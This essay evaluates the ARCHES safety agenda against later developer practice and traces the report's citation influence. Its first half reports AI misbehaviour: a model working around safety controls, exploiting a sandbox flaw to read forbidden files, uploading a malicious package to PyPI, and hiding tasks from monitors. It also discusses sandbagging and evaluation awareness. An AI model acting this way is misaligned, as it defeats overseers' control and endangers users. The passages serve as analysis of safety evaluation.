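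The September system card does contain figures for narrower risks. For instance, Anthropic's monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it checked. This rate covers only detected misbehaviour, so it depends on how much the monitoring misses, and it isn't a forecast that anyone can compare with later events.

Some important judgements have rested on much less data. In February 2026 Anthropic assessed the risk that its models could automate research. According to METR's review, most of the relevant tests had become too easy to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

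A numerical probability would also make disagreements easier to understand. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold for automated research, partly because AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the company's pace of progress. Two months later, METR estimated that AI was speeding up the company's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's next model, objected to the company's decision that this model hadn't crossed the threshold either. With an estimate so close to 2, it would help to know how likely the true figure is to be higher than 2. Mowshowitz calls the risk judgements "a function of vibes", but he thinks most of the resulting decisions are good and tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is low.

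### Putting numbers on an argument

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Steve Barrett and colleagues examined how to attach confidence levels to a safety case, using the example of an argument that a model is not capable enough to help with cyberattacks. They had language models act as a panel of experts and estimate the probability of each basic claim. They found it difficult to put numbers on confidence, but the attempt helped improve the argument.

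Part of the difficulty is that confidence in an argument falls quickly when every step has to hold. If an argument has eight steps and each has a 95% chance of being right given the ones before it, the whole argument has a 66% chance of being right. The system could still be safe if the argument fails, so the probability that it is safe may be higher than 66%.

Separate pieces of evidence for the same claim have the opposite effect, because each adds confidence. Anthropic supports its claim that unnoticed severe misalignment is "very unlikely" with four smaller claims, two that it is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Suppose a team starts with a 20% probability that its model is misaligned, and each of four findings is three times as likely if the model is safe. If the findings are independent, the probability falls to about 0.3%. But if all four depend on the same assumption,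 such as that the model doesn't recognise tests, they may be worth little more than one finding, which would lower the probability only to about 8%. The main uncertainty is then how much the findings have in common, which readers can't tell from a list of claims.

### Why a clean record is weak evidence

Researchers can check a model's confidence in its answers by asking it thousands of questions, since wrong answers in a test do no harm. In 1,000 questions, a model that is right 99% of the time will make about 10 mistakes and one that is right 95% of the time will make about 50, so researchers can easily tell them apart.

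Releases are few, and a single failure could be a catastrophe. Suppose a developer has released 20 systems safely. The probability of that record is:

- 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82 if each release has a 99% chance of being safe
- 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36 if each release has a 95% chance of being safe

The clean record is only about 2.3 times as likely in the first case. Someone who had considered the two equally likely beforehand should now give the safer one a probability of about 70%. It would take 73 safe releases to favour it by 20 to 1. If the 95% figure were true, the chance of getting that far without a catastrophe would be only about 2%.

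The calculation also assumes that every release carries the same risk, but each new model is usually more capable than the last. Twenty safe releases of weaker systems provide little evidence about a much stronger one. And if a failure meant extinction, every surviving developer would have a clean record.

Developers could build a more useful record by forecasting smaller events. Before a release, they could state the probability that monitoring will find a serious attempt to evade controls within three months, then grade the forecast with a measure such as the Brier score. They could also test their auditors on models with planted faults and publish the share of faults found. The results would give people a reason to trust or distrust the developers' estimates of catastrophic risk, though even good results would not establish that those estimates are calibrated.

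### A system that can mislead its assessors

Critch and Krueger worried that a system capable of planning might deceive the people assessing it. Anthropic addresses this worry in its reports. In the one on Opus 4.6, it argued that the model was not good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence, an argument that gets harder to make as models improve.

Anthropic measures this ability by instructing a model to carry out a hidden task while another AI model watches for suspicious behaviour. On a test called LinuxArena, Mythos 5.1 succeeded unnoticed in up to 22% of attempts without written reasoning and 13.9% with it. Mythos Preview had reached 15% in both settings, but against the weaker monitor used when it was assessed. Because the models were told to deceive, these results do not show that they tend to do so on their own.

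A model might also deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Anthropic checked for this by having another model examine 500 transcripts from biology tests and 300 from cybersecurity tests, and found no convincing sign of it. If the examining model could recognise every case, finding none in 300 transcripts would suggest a rate below about 1%. But it read only the transcripts, so a model that hid its intentions well might have gone undetected.

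Models can also distort an assessment by recognising that they are being tested. Anthropic announced its newest models in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Using evidence from inside the model, the company judged that awareness of being tested had influenced a concrete choice in 43% of the audit conversations with Mythos 5.2, up from 35% with Mythos 5.1. The critic cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

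Some models may behave better when they think they are being watched, so a test could make them look safer than they are. But Anthropic also found cases in which Mythos 5.1 represented a situation as fake and complied with a request it was supposed to refuse. In such cases a test could make the model look more dangerous than it is.

Claude models now do much of the assessing, as investigators, monitors and judges. Mythos 5.1 scored a conversation containing bad behaviour more leniently, by about 0.1 points out of 10, when Anthropic told it that another copy of Claude had written the conversation. The bias is tiny, but it shows that the assessors may share weaknesses with the system they assess.

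### Formal proof is still missing

The September system card covers seven areas, from biological weapons to the model's own welfare, but not formal verification. Anthropic tests its models extensively and then judges whether to deploy them. Critch and Krueger called relying entirely on tests at this stage "perhaps even reckless" for systems that could be prepotent or misaligned.

The eight-claim safety case makes its assumptions explicit, so one could argue that it already goes some way towards Direction 3. However, it requires someone to judge at every step whether the evidence is strong enough, whereas in the ARCHES bridge example the conclusion follows from the assumptions by arithmetic. Two careful readers of the safety case can therefore accept the same facts and reach different conclusions.

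Proofs about the software around the model would be a realistic start. During outside testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. Engineers could try to prove that a simple sandbox blocks this kind of access, which would cover one narrow risk without anyone having to understand the model.

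### Better decisions or false confidence?

The case for using incomplete methods now is that developers are releasing models anyway. Without the probe, Anthropic would have had to screen traffic another way or restrict Fable 5.1 further. Without the autoencoder, it would have known less about whether the model knowingly fabricated its results. Publishing the argument also helps. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was at first sceptical of the company's risk reports but came to value them because they contained alarming information that the company did not have to disclose.

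The case against is that partial evidence can make a decision look better supported than it is. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. Anthropic's recent history gives this concern some support. In a cybersecurity test, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository from which most Python software is installed. Anthropic had described milder forms of the same recklessness in earlier system cards, but it considered this incident more serious than anything in them and so had underestimated how bad the problem could get.

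Partial use of the methods seems to have improved decisions about safeguards, where developers can test a probe on known examples and correct its mistakes. False confidence is a greater danger when a developer treats a lack of worrying findings as evidence that a model is aligned, since nobody knows how much the inspection would have missed. Anthropic limits this danger by combining inspection with other evidence and publishing its doubts. It also raised its risk rating in August, which shows that it is willing to become less confident. But it still judged the risk acceptable at the higher rating, and the methods ARCHES called for are not yet good enough to check that judgement.

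### Assurance lags behind method

| Direction | Method | Assurance | Main gap in assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Partly delivered | Partly delivered | Inspection cannot rule out a hidden danger |
| Calibrated confidence | Partly delivered | Not delivered | No probability of safety with a record to support it |
| Formal verification | Partly delivered | Not delivered | No proof about the model or its effects on society |

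Transparency gets the higher grade because inspection now supplies some of the evidence for releases and, through the probe, affects what the public can use. It is near the bottom of "partly delivered" because most of the assurance still comes from tests of behaviour. The detailed figures in the system cards are the best argument for grading calibrated confidence higher, but they are results from particular tests, and nobody has shown that they predict how often a released model will cause harm. The safety case makes the grade for formal verification look slightly harsh, but it is still a well-organised judgement rather than a formal proof.

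Anthropic now considers it plausible, though unlikely, that systems like Mythos 5.1 could take misaligned actions that substantially and irreversibly raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. This falls short of prepotence, but the risk is serious enough that what ARCHES called for is already needed. The two grades of "not delivered" therefore describe a real failure to provide it.

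## Tracing whether the report influenced later work

The techniques behind Directions 1 to 3 have improved a great deal since 2020, but ARCHES may not have contributed to this. Critch and Krueger expected many of their directions to attract work for other reasons. Showing influence requires evidence that someone took up one of these topics, or approached it differently, because of ARCHES.

### What influence should leave behind

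A later paper may cite ARCHES, researchers may adopt its terms, a funder may ask for the research it describes, or a student may write a thesis on one of its directions. Someone may also say that reading it changed their plans.

Certain traces should exist in nearly every case of real influence. If ARCHES shaped a whole field, researchers in that field must have known about it, and their surveys should mention it. Political scientists call looking for such a trace a hoop test, because a claim has to get through the hoop to survive. Passing the test proves little, since researchers know of many works that never affected them.

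Other traces are rare but hard to explain without influence, such as a funder's statement that it took its list of topics from ARCHES. Political scientists call this kind of evidence a smoking gun. Finding it nearly proves influence, but a report can often influence later work without leaving such evidence.

Suppose someone starts with a 30% probability that ARCHES influenced a field, and assigns these invented probabilities to two traces.

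| Trace | Chance of the trace if ARCHES had influence | Chance if it had none | Estimate if the trace is there | Estimate if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading researchers know of ARCHES (hoop test) | 95% | 50% | 45% | 4% |
| A funder credits ARCHES for its topics (smoking gun) | 20% | 1% | 90% | 26% |

Failing the hoop test nearly rules influence out, but the lack of a smoking gun barely changes the estimate.

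### What the citations do

Authors often cite a work only to show that other people share a concern, so citation counts can mislead. A better check is whether the argument would change without the citation.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites ARCHES at least twice, once to support a definition of formal verification for AI and once to support the general statement that interpretability could advance the science of AI and make advanced systems easier to control. Both times, it cites ARCHES alongside the 2024 proposal for guaranteed safe AI and a 2023 paper by Tegmark and Omohundro. Without ARCHES, both sentences would still have two sources and the argument would be the same. The paper's examples of actual progress towards verification are the proofs that Gross and colleagues built from explanations of small transformers, and attempts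 to convert simple networks into ordinary programs.

Nearly 30 researchers from AI companies, universities and research groups contributed to that review. The citations therefore show that ARCHES was known near the centre of the field. The claim that it influenced later work had to pass this hoop test, but passing it does not show that the report changed anyone's research.

ARCHES does worse when judged by mentions in surveys. Neither the history by Saphra and Wiegreffe nor the survey by Barez and colleagues, whose references fill nearly 50 pages, cites ARCHES, although both trace the origins of interpretability. This is strong evidence against ARCHES having shaped the field as a whole, although it could still have influenced individual researchers. They provide much less evidence about its influence on calibration and formal verification, where a more important citation could still turn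 up.

### Terms and ways of describing the danger

Critch and Krueger built their report around the term "prepotence" and sorted research by who delegates to whom. Neither prepotence nor delegation appears in the headings of the reviews by Sharkey and colleagues and Barez and colleagues. The report also uses "comprehension" and "control", but these words are so common that finding them in the reviews would be little evidence of influence.

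There is little sign that the ARCHES term "prepotence" caught on, though another new term from 2020 did catch on in this field. "Mechanistic interpretability" first appeared in public about three months before ARCHES. Chris Olah introduced it to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's answer, and it has since become the name of a whole community.

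In ARCHES, Critch and Krueger also described the danger in an unusual way, classifying AI systems by their effects on society. They avoided relying on the idea of superintelligence and tried not to base arguments on a system's "beliefs" or "desires". Much of the later safety research on interpretability looks for hidden goals and deliberate deception, which are closer to the ideas they set aside. This suggests that most of the researchers learned to think about the danger from other works, though ARCHES may still have influenced them, since they could accept its practical requests without its vocabulary.

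### Open Philanthropy's 2021 call

In October 2021 Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for alignment research on deep learning systems. Applicants could normally request up to $1 million over two years. Two of the call's four topics, interpretability and "truthful and honest AI", overlap with Directions 1 and 2. If ARCHES influenced funding, this call is a likely place to find evidence of it, but the call's main text does not mention ARCHES.

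Olah wrote the detailed description of that topic for Bergal and Beckstead, who published it in *Interpretability* (2021). Olah argued that developers can test only for problems they expect. Software engineers catch many unexpected faults by reading the code. If researchers could translate a trained network into algorithms that people understand, auditors could do the same for AI.

This is close to the ARCHES argument for inspecting a system before release. But Olah built on the Circuits series, which he and his colleagues had started before ARCHES came out. To explain how a model might behave well in training and badly afterwards, he cited Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a paper by Hubinger and colleagues on learned goals. He did not mention ARCHES there, although it would have been relevant.

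Olah's requests were also much more specific. He asked whether researchers could "unfold" a network so that its neurons no longer mixed concepts, and whether sparser activations or weights would help. Researchers later pursued these ideas with sparse autoencoders and, at OpenAI, weight-sparse transformers. He also proposed "model diffing", which compares two models' internal workings so that auditors can concentrate on what has changed. Barez and colleagues now give that topic its own section. ARCHES had suggested only that measures of transparency might guide training. A researcher planning any of these projects would have found Olah's text more useful than ARCHES, but may not have needed either.

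Owain Evans wrote the description of truthful and honest AI. He wanted researchers to train language models to state calibrated uncertainty in words, for example by adding "40% confidence" to a claim, and called this "relatively unexplored". He also distinguished a model's confidence in a claim from the probability it assigns to a particular string of words. This distinction matters for language models but not for the classifiers that ARCHES cited. His discussion of calibration refers to 2020 work by Hendrycks and colleagues, not to ARCHES.

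Evans hoped that an honest system could report the likely consequences of its own actions, so that people could use those reports in training. This partly resembles Direction 2, but he did not propose a calibrated probability that a whole system is aligned. Another research agenda, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021), also listed calibrated and honest outputs among the open problems.

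### Where the money went

Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* gives a total of $14,459,002, awarded in April 2022. This total covers four topics, not only interpretability. Of the 24 recipients listed, seven worked on human feedback, seven on truthful and honest AI, two on measuring risks, and apparently six on interpretability. The other two fall outside these groups.

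There is no breakdown by topic. If the list is complete and nobody received more than the usual limit, interpretability got at most $6 million, or about 41% of the $14.5 million total. Open Philanthropy later gave Northeastern University another $562,128 for David Bau's research on interpreting language models, in a separate grant not included in that total.

Some recipients later produced relevant work. Monte MacDiarmid used probes to detect planted deceptive behaviour, and Samuel Bowman became the first author of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk. They might have done similar work without the grants, but the path from the call to a grant and then to the recipient's later work is documented. ARCHES offered no money, so any influence it had would be harder to trace.

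### Links between people

The most promising of those routes is personal contact. In the acknowledgements of ARCHES, Critch thanks 18 people for conversations about existential risk that each lasted at least three hours. They include Evans, Rohin Shah and Owen Cotton-Barratt. Shah and Cotton-Barratt later advised Evans on his part of the 2021 call.

Similar links exist for the other two directions. Roger Grosse commented on a draft of ARCHES and later received one of the 2022 grants, apparently for interpretability. Lawrence Chan also commented on a draft and later worked with Gross on proofs about small transformers. Stuart Russell, another of the 18, later co-authored the proposal for guaranteed safe AI.

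These links pass another hoop test, since all these people had a chance to learn what ARCHES proposed. But the acknowledgements show that they helped Critch and Krueger, so they may have influenced the report rather than been influenced by it. Russell clearly had some influence on it, since Direction 3 takes up a priority he had set out in 2015. The community was also small in 2020, so a grader would expect many such links even if ARCHES had changed nothing.

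Krueger's later work is better evidence that at least one author kept pursuing these aims. He co-wrote *Safety Cases* and a 2024 paper arguing that auditors need more than the ability to query a model from outside. Sharkey and colleagues cite the paper on audits in several places, including for the idea of evaluations that look inside a model. Removing those citations would change their review more than removing the citation of ARCHES. However, Krueger had already helped write the 2018 agenda that proposed safety certificates, so his later papers may continue an interest he had before ARCHES.

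Critch may have had more influence through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which he founded in 2017, than through the report. The initiative supported the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which Saphra and Wiegreffe name as a key entry point since 2021 for people who come to interpretability from outside machine learning. If some MATS participants owe their careers partly to Critch, that is a reason to credit him, but it does not show that any of them read ARCHES.

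### An older community and a newer one

Saphra and Wiegreffe describe how concern about extinction changed the study of neural networks' inner workings. Language researchers had been doing this work for years when a second group arrived, mostly after 2020. Its members came from outside language research, and some from outside machine learning. Many came because they believed language models might threaten humanity and that understanding the models could reduce the danger.

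The newcomers formed a separate community. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed publishing it at all, fearing it would help developers build more dangerous systems. Critch and Krueger had warned of a similar side effect in Direction 1, but the argument is simple enough that others could have reached it independently.

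Researchers in the older community complained that the newcomers were reinventing probes and ignoring about five years of relevant work. Some popular beginners' guides started their account of language-model research in 2021 or 2022. This makes the missing citations to ARCHES somewhat weaker evidence against its influence, because a group that overlooked its closest technical predecessors might also have failed to cite a work that influenced it. But Olah cited Bostrom and Hubinger, which shows that members of the newer community did cite arguments about catastrophic risk when they needed them.

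Charities concerned about existential risk gave millions of dollars to mechanistic interpretability, and students wanted to work on it. Many language researchers then began to use the label for their own work. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the newer community with the field's recent popularity, but note that some people worried about catastrophic AI risk doubt the value of interpretability.

This is good evidence that concern about existential risk brought people and money into the field. It is much weaker evidence that ARCHES did, because ARCHES expressed a concern that Bostrom and others had already spread. Crediting ARCHES with part of the effect would require showing that it persuaded people whom those earlier works had not, or directed people to different research. Critch and Krueger did not try to persuade sceptics, so ARCHES most plausibly influenced the choices of people who were already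 worried.

### Language models, law and commerce

Language models are the most obvious rival explanation for the growth in interpretability. Sharkey and colleagues describe the study of general mechanisms as a response to models, such as GPT-3, that could handle a wider range of problems. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that many researchers moved from images to language as such models improved. Olah's group made this change in 2021, after several members had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic.

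GPT-3 and ARCHES appeared almost together, so the dates of later research alone don't show how much each influenced it. The content of that research is more informative. Researchers discovered induction heads in language models, and Evans used GPT-3 as an example of a model that often fails to be truthful. Researchers who had read nothing about existential risk would still have encountered these systems and their mistakes.

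Law and business also increased demand for this work. Sharkey and colleagues point out that European data protection law, adopted in 2016, gives people rights to an explanation of some automated decisions. The EU's AI Act now requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Companies have commercial reasons to understand faults in their products, and their research teams strongly influence interpretability research. Calibration is also commercially valuable because users need to know when to check an answer.

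Formal verification was also developing independently of the report, and its annual contest still includes the aircraft networks from 2017. A manufacturer that wants to prove that a controller is stable has a reason to fund this work even if it isn't worried about human extinction.

ARCHES could have made a small contribution alongside these causes. But they explain why each field would have grown without it and, in several cases, why researchers chose the problems they did.

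### What growth figures count

Open Philanthropy's spending gives a rough idea of the growth in funding for AI safety research. In a 2025 call, it expected to spend about $40 million over five months, nearly 2.8 times what it awarded in April 2022. The comparison is loose because the 2025 figure was a plan, the 2022 figure was a record of grants, and the calls covered different subjects. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide for applicants, describes 21 research areas, compared with four in 2021. Neither total shows how much funding for interpretability grew.

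Counts of papers can mislead even more if they rely on a label. Suppose researchers publish 100 papers a year on the insides of language models, and 10 of them use the term "mechanistic interpretability". A few years later they still publish 100, but 80 use the term because it has become fashionable. A search for the term would find eight times as many papers, with no increase in research. The actual amount of research has also grown, but given how Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the label's spread, a search would overstate that growth.

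Another problem with a count limited to language models is that much of any rise would reflect the general move to such models, which affected almost every topic in AI. Language research started from a low base within machine learning. Saphra had found that more than three times as many papers at ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, cited the main computer-vision conference as cited any of the main language conferences.

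Even a perfect count would measure only how much the field grew. To estimate the effect of ARCHES, a grader would need to compare that growth with what would have happened without the report.

### Direction 5 as a comparison

One way to approximate that comparison is to look at a direction with less outside demand, such as Direction 5, on predictive models of bounded rationality. The report made the same kind of argument about extinction for all 29 directions. If that argument could influence research on its own, it should also have influenced research on topics that companies and regulators had little reason to support.

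Every person and every machine is a bounded reasoner, meaning one with limited computing power. Direction 5 asked for models that predict which decisions such a reasoner can make correctly with the resources it has. An observer has to know what people can do before inferring what they want. Critch and Krueger compare this to judging a law student who fails an exam. The failure probably shows a lack of ability if the student has a poor memory and reads slowly, but it more likely shows a lack of interest if the student has an excellent memory and reads fast.

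The connection to extinction is indirect but important. With a reliable upper limit on what a system could do with a given amount of computing power, regulators could tell whether the system might be prepotent, and could limit the computing power of AI systems so that people kept enough control.

Ordinary probability theory does not provide such a limit, because it assumes that a reasoner gives equivalent statements the same probability. Proving that two statements are equivalent can take a lot of computation, so a real reasoner may believe one and doubt the other. In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues, including Critch, proposed a model called a logical inductor, whose beliefs come to satisfy the laws of probability over time. ARCHES identified two gaps in this theory, which gave no upper limit on a reasoner's abilities and no useful estimate of how much computation a task would need.

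The 2021 call is one small test of whether anyone took up this request. None of its four topics covers a theory of bounded rationality. The nearest is measuring and forecasting risks, which includes how risks change as systems improve, and only two of the 24 named recipients worked on it. This is weak evidence that the argument in ARCHES was not enough by itself to attract money, because the call was limited to deep learning and would have excluded most purely theoretical work anyway.

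There was also some demand for Direction 5. Critch and Krueger noted that a good theory would save developers money by making many machine-learning experiments unnecessary. In January 2020, before ARCHES appeared, OpenAI researchers found that a language model's prediction error falls in a regular way as developers train it with more computing power. This gave companies a practical forecasting tool, although it does not set an upper limit on what a system can do.

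A stronger test would be to find out who worked on the two gaps in the theory of logical inductors after 2020, and why. Rapid progress on them would be better evidence of ARCHES's influence than the growth of interpretability, because fewer other causes could explain it. Even so, Critch helped develop the original theory, and researchers might have continued that work without reading ARCHES. Slow progress would also be hard to interpret, because the mathematics may simply be difficult.

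## Deciding what credit the report deserves

ARCHES could deserve credit even if it changed nobody's research, for example for having been right early. "Credit" covers at least four achievements, and each needs its own evidence.

| Kind of credit | What the work did | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Origination | It proposed an idea first | Dates, and a search for earlier versions |
| Counterfactual | It made later work happen, or happen sooner | Signs that people acted on it, and a comparison with what they would have done anyway |
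| Anticipation | It foresaw a development | A dated statement that could have turned out wrong, and a better record than guessing would give |
| Connection | It put existing work to a new purpose | A link that was new and sound, and for full credit, people who used it |

A weather forecaster who predicts a storm earns anticipation credit but no counterfactual credit. Connection credit is less familiar, but it can be worth more than credit for origination. In a 1979 passage quoted in LITFL's *Stigler’s Law of Eponymy*, a medical education web page, Ravitch argued that a physician who persuades colleagues to adopt a procedure matters more to the sick than one who devised it earlier but failed to get it adopted.

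### Would somebody else have said it?

The sociologist Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, discusses the thousands of recorded cases in which scientists independently made the same discovery, which he called "multiples". He thought they suggest that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers turn to the problem. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his stronger hypothesis from 1961 that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, so that a discovery made only once is the exception that needs explaining.

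The first three directions in ARCHES fit this pattern. Earlier agendas had recommended all three by 2018, so ARCHES deserves no credit for originating them, and somebody would probably have recommended them again soon even without it.

But Merton warned that inevitability holds only under conditions that nobody has properly identified. Historians know which scientists solved a problem but usually don't know how many others tried and failed. That number matters, because if five groups each have an independent 20% chance of making a certain proposal in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. With only one group, the chance is 20%.

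In 2020 many groups were recommending interpretability, so another call for it was close to inevitable. A technical report that tied interpretability to human survival was less likely, because very few people wrote technical agendas about human extinction. This is the best reason to consider ARCHES for connection credit.

Merton also rejected the idea that all but one of the discoverers in a multiple are superfluous, since scientists often overlook a published idea until somebody publishes it again. ARCHES could have been useful in this way even where it contained nothing new. But it deserves counterfactual credit for this only if some readers took up one of these topics after the earlier agendas had failed to reach or persuade them.

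The name an idea ends up with doesn't show who had it first. In 1980 the statistician Stephen Stigler proposed, partly as a joke, that no scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer. Hubble's law, which describes the expansion of the universe, is one example, since Georges Lemaître derived it two years before Edwin Hubble did. Stigler's law is another, since Stigler credited the idea to Merton. A grader should therefore not count it against ARCHES that the field adopted other people's labels, especially when its older researchers complain that newcomers renamed their methods.

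### Absorbed without a citation

Physicists who write about general relativity rarely cite Einstein's 1915 paper, because readers already know where the theory came from. Merton used the term "obliteration by incorporation" for when an idea becomes so familiar that people use it without citing its source.

The claim that ARCHES was influential would be impossible to disprove if a defender explained the scarcity of important citations in the same way, by saying that researchers absorbed its ideas so completely that they forgot where they got them. Citations would then count as evidence of influence and missing citations as evidence of even deeper influence, so a report that everyone ignored would be judged just as influential as one that everyone absorbed.

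In practice the two cases look different, because absorption leaves traces. In *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023) used machine learning to search the full text of physics papers for phrases that specialists associate with a particular discovery. They counted a paper as a "hidden citation" if it used such a phrase without citing the work that founded the topic, and they found 343 topics with hidden citations. On average, a founding paper had about as many hidden citations as ordinary ones. The 1981 paper on cosmic inflation had 8.8 times as many, although Meng and colleagues treat their figures for individual papers as provisional.

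These founding papers were well known, with an average of 434 ordinary citations, compared with 1.4 for all the physics papers in the collection. Each also had a phrase specific enough for specialists to identify it, as "quantum discord" identifies one paper from 2001. A phrase as general as "quantum mechanics" would not identify any particular paper. Meng and colleagues found that the chance that a paper using the phrase also cited the founding paper fell by about 20% over 20 years. For three of the four topics they examined most closely, about 60% of the hidden citations came with a reference to another work that cited the founding paper.

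The result depends on how one counts. McCain (2012), in *Assessing Obliteration by Incorporation*, studied 1,040 articles that used a variant of the term "evolutionarily stable strategies", a concept in biology associated with John Maynard Smith. In 2002, the peak year, 62% of the articles did not cite his relevant work. The percentages were lower when McCain looked at the sentences that used the term and excluded those that cited someone else for the concept.

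A second study, McCain's *Assessing obliteration by incorporation in a full-text database*, examined "bounded rationality", Herbert Simon's term for the subject of Direction 5. Many of the works cited in place of Simon's themselves cited him. A search of database records alone would have missed over 90% of the articles, because they used the phrase only in the main text.

These findings suggest a test. A grader should accept that researchers absorbed ARCHES only if it passes four checks, fixed before anyone looks at the results:

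1. Specialists associate some phrase or argument with ARCHES and not with earlier work.
2. Later authors use it in their main text without citing ARCHES.
3. Earlier authors did cite ARCHES for it, and the share who do so has fallen.
4. The works that authors now cite instead lead back to ARCHES within a step or two.

ARCHES fails the first check on present evidence. "Prepotence" points to ARCHES, but there is little sign that other researchers adopted it. They use "transparency", "calibration" and "formal verification" constantly, but those terms are much older. Critch and Krueger need not have chosen the phrase themselves. Meng and colleagues found that the phrase did not appear in the title or abstract of 78.8% of founding papers, which suggests that other people usually supply it. Someone could have coined a name for, say, the demand that developers have a calibrated probability of safety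 before release, but no such name is in common use.

The fourth check also counts against the report. Chris Olah's 2021 case for interpretability, which helped direct funding, traces back to his own earlier research and to work by Bostrom and Hubinger.

Failing the test does not prove that ARCHES had no influence. Meng and colleagues studied successful topics in physics, and a report could change the plans of a few dozen readers without producing any phrase. Evidence for that kind of influence should come from what those readers remember or wrote at the time. Finding a distinctive argument from ARCHES in later papers through a full-text search would also be a reason to reconsider its influence.

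### Critch's forecast for interpretability

The best evidence for crediting the report with foresight is in a November 2020 article, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020). Critch scored how neglected ten research areas were in 2015 and 2020, and how neglected they would be in 2030. He called the scores "entirely subjective" and said he had formed his views mostly while working on ARCHES. Interpretability's score fell from 8/10 in 2015 to 6/10 in 2020, with a forecast of 2/10 for 2030. He expected companies to find that they could develop products faster if their engineers understood the systems better, and he thought this would become "a crucial bottleneck" for many of them.

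Critch predicted that neglect would fall in all ten areas, so getting the direction right deserves little credit. The sizes of the predicted falls are more informative. Between 2020 and 2030, he predicted a drop of four points for interpretability and for multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several AI systems to interact, two points for accountability and for robustness to changing conditions, and one point for each of the other six areas. He therefore expected neglect of interpretability to fall much faster than, for example, neglect of research on the foundations of agency, which he moved only from 8 to 7.

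In December 2026 the forecast has four years left. If neglect fell in a straight line from 6 to 2, it would be about 3.6 now, but Critch did not define the scale, so nobody can check that figure. Most signs support his forecast. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) wrote of an "incredible" pace of innovation and a fast-growing number of successes. He was preparing for a meeting of academic and industry researchers that Anthropic had organised with Goodfire, an interpretability company. In 2020 such a meeting would have been small and unusual. But Potts also wrote that researchers in the field were still used to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal.

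Critch judged interpretability neglected "relative to its value", and that value rises as systems become more dangerous, so the field could grow tenfold and still be too small. Growth may also be uneven. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers wrote in 2025 that their skills transferred well to important and neglected problems outside classic interpretability.

Critch's number has held up better than the reason he gave for it. Models have become far more capable since 2020 while researchers could explain only a little of what happens inside them, so interpretability has not yet been a crucial bottleneck for product development. Much of the early funding came from charities worried about catastrophe. Still, companies employ many of the leading researchers, and the work has had a commercial benefit, since Anthropic's probe for cybersecurity requests helped it offer Claude Fable 5.1 to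 the public.

In a LessWrong discussion, *a rocket interpretability analogy*, one commenter doubts that developers have much incentive to fund interpretability. If it helps them mainly by improving their intuitions, the commenter argues, nobody can tell which project deserves credit, and organisations tend to underfund such work. The commenter is also unsure that these intuitions have helped much in making models more capable.

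For now, it is fair to say that Critch was right that interpretability would grow quickly, and partly right about why. By 2030 a grader could test this more precisely by ranking all ten areas by how much less neglected they had become and comparing that ranking with his. The comparison would not cover Directions 2 and 3, because his table has no row for calibration or formal verification.

### The better the forecast, the weaker the causal claim

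ARCHES predicted that companies would pay for interpretability because they need it. If that is right, the field would have grown even if nobody had read ARCHES, so the more accurate the prediction, the less of the growth ARCHES can have caused.

Some invented figures show the trade-off. Suppose researchers published 100 papers on interpretability in 2020 and 1,000 in 2026, an increase of 900. If they would have published 900 in 2026 without ARCHES, the report deserves credit for at most 100 of the extra papers, or 11%. If they would have published only 200, it could deserve credit for up to 800, or 89%, but then Critch would have been wrong to expect commercial demand to cause most of the growth.

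A forecast can help bring about what it describes, and Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for this. Critch told readers that getting involved in interpretability was "a pretty robustly safe and valuable career move", and some of them may have taken the advice. If so, the article would deserve counterfactual credit, but establishing that would require the usual evidence that particular people changed their plans. ARCHES could also have influenced the purpose of the research without affecting how much of it was done, and the forecast doesn't bear on that claim.

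### Three hits from a list of 29

All three directions are now active fields, but how much credit ARCHES deserves for foresight depends on how common such growth was across research areas.

Suppose that 80% of the areas that were active in 2020 would have grown by now whatever anyone wrote. This figure is illustrative, as are the others in this calculation. If the areas grew or shrank independently, somebody who picked three at random would be right about all of them with probability

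0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

or about half the time. Research areas in AI tend to rise together, because the same money and the same new models support many of them, so the true chance would be higher than 51%. It could be as high as 80% if they all moved as one.

An expert who picks growing areas 95% of the time would get three out of three with a probability of 0.86, only about 1.7 times the figure for random picks. Three successes are therefore very weak evidence that the person choosing had any skill.

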